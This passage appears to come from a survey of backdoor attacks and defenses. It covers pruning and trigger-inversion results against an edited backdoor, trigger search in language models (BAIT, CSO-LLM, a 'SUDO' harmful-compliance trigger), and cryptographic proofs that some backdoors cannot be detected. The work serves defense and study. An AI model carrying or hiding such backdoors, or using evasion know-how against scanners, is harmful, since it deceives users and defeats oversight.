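| Defense | What it does | Poisoned patch: success rate afterwards | DFBA: success rate afterwards |
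|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then retrains | 72% | 0% |
| ANP | Removes neurons that cause errors when their weights are disturbed | 1% | 10% |
| CLP | Removes neurons whose weights could amplify small input changes unusually strongly | 49% | 10% |
| RNP | Makes the network unlearn and relearn its task to expose backdoor neurons | 14% | 1% |
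| Ordinary fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 44% | 10% |
| I-BAU | Searches for harmful input changes and trains the network to resist them | 76% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it | 13% | 100% |

The two defenses that search for input changes had no effect on DFBA, while all four pruning methods nearly eliminated it. A neuron that never responds to clean images provides no gradient for a search to follow, but a defender who looks for inactive neurons can easily find it. The two backdoors used different triggers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of editing. BTI-DBF(U) also failed completely on two backdoors learned in training, one of which used a blended picture as its trigger.

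Cao and colleagues had reported much better results for their attack, which in their tests kept a 100% success rate after fine-tuning and after the two pruning methods used in both studies. They had adapted the attack to survive pruning, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the conflicting results for ordinary fine-tuning are harder to explain.

Xu and colleagues also ran five trigger-inversion detectors, including Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, but only on their own new attack, which uses training. No detector caught more than 5 of 20 networks at any poisoning rate. This is further evidence that a backdoor can evade these detectors without a direct edit, but it doesn't show how the newer detectors would do on DFBA.

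Other attackers flip individual bits of the weights stored in memory. Xu and colleagues name three such attacks, T-BFA, TBT and ProFlip, but test none of them.

None of these three studies ran ABS or K-Arm on an edited network. Qi and colleagues used only one inversion detector, Neural Cleanse, and the other two studies tested 6 and 17 defenses. Testing ABS on DFBA would be especially interesting because DFBA uses a single neuron in most layers, which fits ABS's assumption that one neuron can reveal the backdoor.

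### Why text triggers need a different search

Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the target class becomes more likely. A language model, however, reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are no intermediate values between tokens. Trying every combination is impractical because, according to *CSO-LLM*, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

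A search for a trigger can use gradients if it represents tokens as points in a continuous space, but the best point may not correspond to any real token. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that such searches can't reliably recover the trigger or the target because the loss swings so sharply.

With a chatbot, the defender may also not know which output the backdoor is meant to produce, because it could be any sentence. An image classifier with ten classes needs only ten trigger searches, one per class.

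### Finding the trigger words

Some methods avoid the unknown target by treating the language model as a classifier. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten small models that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Five were clean, and the other five had learned from poisoned data to answer "positive" when the prompt contained "Tell me seriously."

Their search scores every token on its own, keeps the best 20, tries adding another token to each, and repeats this up to a length of three tokens. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the second step considers roughly 600,000 additions, plus reorderings, instead of 900 million pairs. The search can miss a trigger whose tokens have little effect alone.

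Natural triggers make the search harder here too. "Magnificent" makes a negative review look more positive in any model, with or without a backdoor. *CSO-LLM*, by the same group, ranked single tokens in one poisoned model by how strongly they pushed reviews toward "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th, so a search that kept only the top 20 would have lost the real trigger at the first step.

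Both papers therefore penalize tokens that resemble ordinary evidence for the target class. In *CSO-LLM*, the search minimizes

M + λC

where M is low when the token pushes the model strongly toward the target class. C is high when the token changes the model's internal features in the same direction as replacing a negative review with a positive one. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. "Effective" drops to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second. Ex-Ray separates natural triggers from planted ones in images on much the same principle.

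Li and colleagues found "seriously" among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models, and their detection scores separated the poisoned models from the clean ones. They report that the full phrase was among the top three candidates for two of the models. The results are promising, but they cover only one trigger phrase, one small model design and a task with two possible answers.

### BAIT: finding the attacker's sentence

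BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target) looks for the output instead of the trigger. It relies on a side effect of how language models learn. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, write the loss for fine-tuning on a prompt c and a response r as

−Σ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

A language model predicts each token of its response from the prompt and the response tokens before it. A poisoned example therefore trains the model to start the attacker's sentence when the prompt contains the trigger, and to continue the sentence once it has started. The model may continue the sentence even when the trigger is absent.

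BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word of the attacker's sentence and looks for a continuation that stays the same across many ordinary prompts. Suppose the sentence is "Your account has expired." If a defender makes the model begin its answers with "Your", a backdoored model may continue with "account has expired" whatever the prompt was, while a clean model's next words will depend on the prompt. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives 150,000 starting points, however long the trigger is.

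*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports BAIT's results on 153 language models with eight designs and six types of attack. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the older methods.

BAIT relies on the backdoor producing a fixed target sentence. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a trained backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "SUDO". The response depends on the request, so there is no single sentence to find, and BAIT classified the one model tested as clean. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which activate when the input reaches a certain length. For these, BAIT either found no meaningful target or returned an unrelated string.

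Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". BAIT's scores suggest that this is too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed target sentence. The claim is more accurate for backdoors triggered by an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which Reese and colleagues give as examples.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

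Shen and colleagues try to find triggers for backdoors whose output varies. They prompt a poisoned model to guess its own trigger instead of using gradients to search over tokens. They add the guess to requests that the model should refuse and check how often it complies. They then use reinforcement learning to reward short guesses that work on many requests.

Early in this training, the model's guesses at the trigger are useless, but within a few steps it abruptly begins to output the right one. Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to filter prompts, with an average detection accuracy of 95.6% across five types of backdoor.

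To use the method, the defender has to know what kind of misbehavior to look for and have the model's fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples. Before the reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues train the model on reversed copies of this data, so that it learns to produce the prompt from the response. A company that fine-tunes models on data from its users could do this, but someone who downloads a hand-edited model could not, because no poisoned examples exist.

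### Edited language models

Researchers have also written backdoors directly into the weights of language models. Reese and colleagues review edits such as BadEdit, which changes a small part of a finished model to link a trigger to the attacker's output. They also review edits that use a concept as the trigger, so any text about a certain topic can activate the backdoor.

It is not yet known whether trigger inversion can find either kind. Li and colleagues tested only poisoned models, and Shen and colleagues mainly study poisoned fine-tuning. BAIT's average of 0.98 doesn't show whether it can detect BadEdit, because BAIT depends on links between the words of the target sentence, which fine-tuning creates as a by-product. An edit might create them too if it makes the model produce a whole sentence, but it could also work through the trigger alone.

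A concept trigger has no exact wording to reconstruct. This could make a search easier, since many phrases would activate the backdoor and finding any one would be enough. But if the topic is naturally associated with the target response, a method that penalizes natural triggers might discard the right phrases.

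## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that no practical method can find certain backdoors, however much trigger searches improve, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. The networks it covers differ a lot from the ones that Neural Cleanse and K-Arm usually scan, so the proofs apply less directly to trigger inversion than the paper's title suggests.

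### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved after a slight change, such as different final digits in the requested amount. Checking the model's accuracy on ordinary applications would not expose the backdoor.

Their definition of undetectability is a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the bank receives an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and the bank must guess which it has. Its advantage is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of a correct answer, so the advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 if the bank is always right. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time algorithm the bank could use, this advantage shrinks toward zero as the problem gets larger. (An algorithm runs in polynomial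 time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) This definition gives no guarantee for a network of any particular size.

Hiding a backdoor is easier for the attacker when the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers than when it also gets every weight. Trigger inversion needs the weights to compute gradients, so only a proof for the second case rules it out as a way of detecting the backdoor.

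### A signature as the trigger

The proof for a bank that can only submit inputs uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues combine an ordinary model with a signature check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker chooses the output. Otherwise, the output is the same as the original model's.

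They prove that this works for any training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they are enough to build secure signatures.

A signature is valid only for the message it was made for, so every image needs its own trigger. The single small patch that Neural Cleanse searches for therefore doesn't exist, even though the change to each image may be tiny. With a 512-bit signature, for example, the attacker would alter at most 513 of the 150,528 color values in a 224×224 image, or about 0.3%.

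The proof does not cover a defender who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that a defender could easily discover it by inspecting the network.

Reading the weights still wouldn't help anyone reconstruct a trigger, because finding any input on which the backdoored and original models disagree would mean forging a signature. A gradient search would therefore fail, although someone who examined the network's structure might notice the backdoor immediately.

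### Backdoors hidden from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove undetectability in the harder version of the game, but only for particular kinds of network. The main kind has a single hidden layer with random weights, and only the output layer is trained. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random weights, hiding a secret key in them.

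If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect this backdoor, even when given all the weights and the training data. Some post-quantum cryptography also relies on these problems being hard. A similar proof for another kind of one-hidden-layer network relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slight extra variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few of many coordinates.

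These proofs cover trigger inversion because a search that uses weights and gradients is one of the algorithms they rule out. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so the trigger's form doesn't protect the backdoor. A search might find an input change that works as a trigger, but it would find such changes about as often in clean networks.

That may well happen with the lattice-based backdoor. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's own. The planted trigger then cannot stand out as an unusually easy way to change the prediction.

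Networks with an untrained random layer differ greatly from the image classifiers in the TrojAI competition. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA result to ordinary pre-trained classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the paper's tests, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12, or about 56% accuracy.

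The proof compares the backdoored network with a clean network that has random noise added to its weights, not with the clean network as originally trained. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that the noisy network classifies every input exactly as the original does, so any sound detector must label it clean.

That reply works if the defender wants to know whether the network contains a backdoor. But the proof doesn't rule out detecting the noise, so a defender could still look for it to find out whether someone has tampered with the weights. The experiments also don't fully match the proof. The backdoored networks lost up to about 8 percentage points of accuracy, so if the noisy reference was as accurate as the original, a defender who knew the original's accuracy could sometimes distinguish the backdoored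 network from the reference.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for certain deep networks with a random, untrained first layer, where even a defender with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage in detecting the backdoor. But their backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output rather than pushing images into a target class, so a trigger search isn't designed to find it.

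### The argument that no defense is complete

Hong and colleagues reach a broader conclusion by a less formal route. They argue that no defense can catch every backdoor in a network supplied by an attacker. Their argument has four premises:

1. The attacker can change any of the network's parameters by any amount. Someone who makes adversarial examples has much less freedom, and might be limited to changing 1,024 pixels by 3% each.
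2. Neural networks can approximate any function, so the hidden behavior can take almost any form.
3. Verifying a network's behavior is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For networks that can run indefinitely, some questions have no general algorithm at all.
4. An attacker who knows how a defense works can adapt the edits to get around it.

They compare the defender to a customer who orders a program and receives only the compiled binary, without the source code. Tools can recognize known malicious code or strip out code that never runs, but no automatic tool can be expected to find every new backdoor.

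The comparison is reasonable, but the premises don't prove the conclusion, which Hong and colleagues present as a belief. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, while a scanner only has to handle the backdoors that attackers actually make. The fourth premise is partly empirical, because adapting can have drawbacks for the attacker. To get past K-Arm's pre-screening, for instance, a poisoning attacker had to give up much of the network's accuracy on clean images.

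Even if the conclusion is right and every scanner misses some backdoors, it doesn't follow that any particular backdoor can evade every scanner. Hong and colleagues themselves say that for any single backdoored network, some defense exists that can detect it.

The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out for their own backdoors, which escape all efficient methods at once. (A detector made to recognize one specific network doesn't contradict them, because the attacker draws a new secret key each time.)

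Neither conclusion shows whether Neural Cleanse will miss a given hand-edited backdoor. Finding out takes an experiment, and the result applies only to the defense tested. The DFBA backdoor, for example, escaped Neural Cleanse but not pruning. Goldwasser and colleagues think some of Hong and colleagues' editing techniques may produce backdoors that are undetectable in the formal sense, but point out that Hong and colleagues neither define nor prove undetectability.

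### Checking inputs instead of models

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function that sorts inputs into two classes, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
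3. The attacker produces a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of losing is at most about ε times the VC dimension, up to a constant factor, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001.

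The defender learns from samples what answer to expect on the suspicious input, repeats this several times, and takes a majority vote. If the function's actual answer differs from the vote, the defender rejects the input.

This procedure takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defense exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that no fast defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method of scrambling programs, both exist. Neural networks can compute the same functions as such circuits, so these results don't guarantee a fast defense for neural networks in general.

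Christiano and colleagues require the trigger to be chosen at random because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the backdoor undetectable, but real attackers do choose their triggers. As of 2026, these results help explain when defense is possible, but they don't provide a ready-made input filter for a large image classifier.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe methods that remove any backdoor a model might have without first checking for one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

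Their starting point is an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The correct answers are 77 and 65, which add up to 42 modulo 100.

If the three calls fail independently, all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker gains little by corrupting the answer to 17 + 25, because the user never asks that question directly.

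This works only if the correct answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for other, random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be removed when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Their proofs rely only on assumptions about the model that the defender can check directly. But there is no obvious way to calculate the label of a stop sign photograph from the labels of other, random images, and they call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

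A simpler method adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this neutralizes any trigger that is small compared with the noise, as long as the correct answers vary smoothly. The method takes little computation, but the defender has to know roughly how large a trigger to expect. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and noise strong enough to neutralize that trigger may make the model useless.

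Defenders already use fine-tuning and pruning, which don't require detecting a backdoor but aren't guaranteed to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent no longer changes its weights. Fine-tuning such a network would leave its backdoor intact.

### Proving how a model was trained

Hong and colleagues suggest that the trainer attach a cryptographic proof that the network came from an agreed training procedure, rather than hand over an arbitrary network for inspection. Someone who edited the weights afterwards could not produce a valid proof for the altered network.

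*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how such a proof could keep the training data private. The trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the data without revealing it. The proof then shows that the trainer used that data, but a trainer who poisoned the data before committing to it could still produce a valid proof.

The random numbers used in training need checking too, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering with them alone. They suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly. They note that the approach suits a customer who only rents computing power. It is much harder to apply when the customer relies on the trainer to decide how to train the model.

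Proving time is the main practical obstacle. Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026) cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a fairly small image network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

Their own protocol is much faster because it proves only how well a finished model does on a test. The trainer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test inputs, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But a backdoored model, hand-edited or not, would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test inputs.

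### Why the proofs don't extend to ordinary poisoning

In every undetectability proof described here, the attacker builds the backdoor by adding a signature check or by carefully choosing random numbers or noise. None of the proofs covers a network that learned its backdoor from triggered, mislabeled images. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

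The best detectors in TrojAI did far better than guessing on its trained backdoors. A single efficient detector that reliably beats guessing is enough to show that a kind of backdoor is not undetectable. Some other trained backdoors evaded nearly every detector in published tests, but those tests covered a limited set of detectors, and a proof of undetectability has to cover every efficient one.
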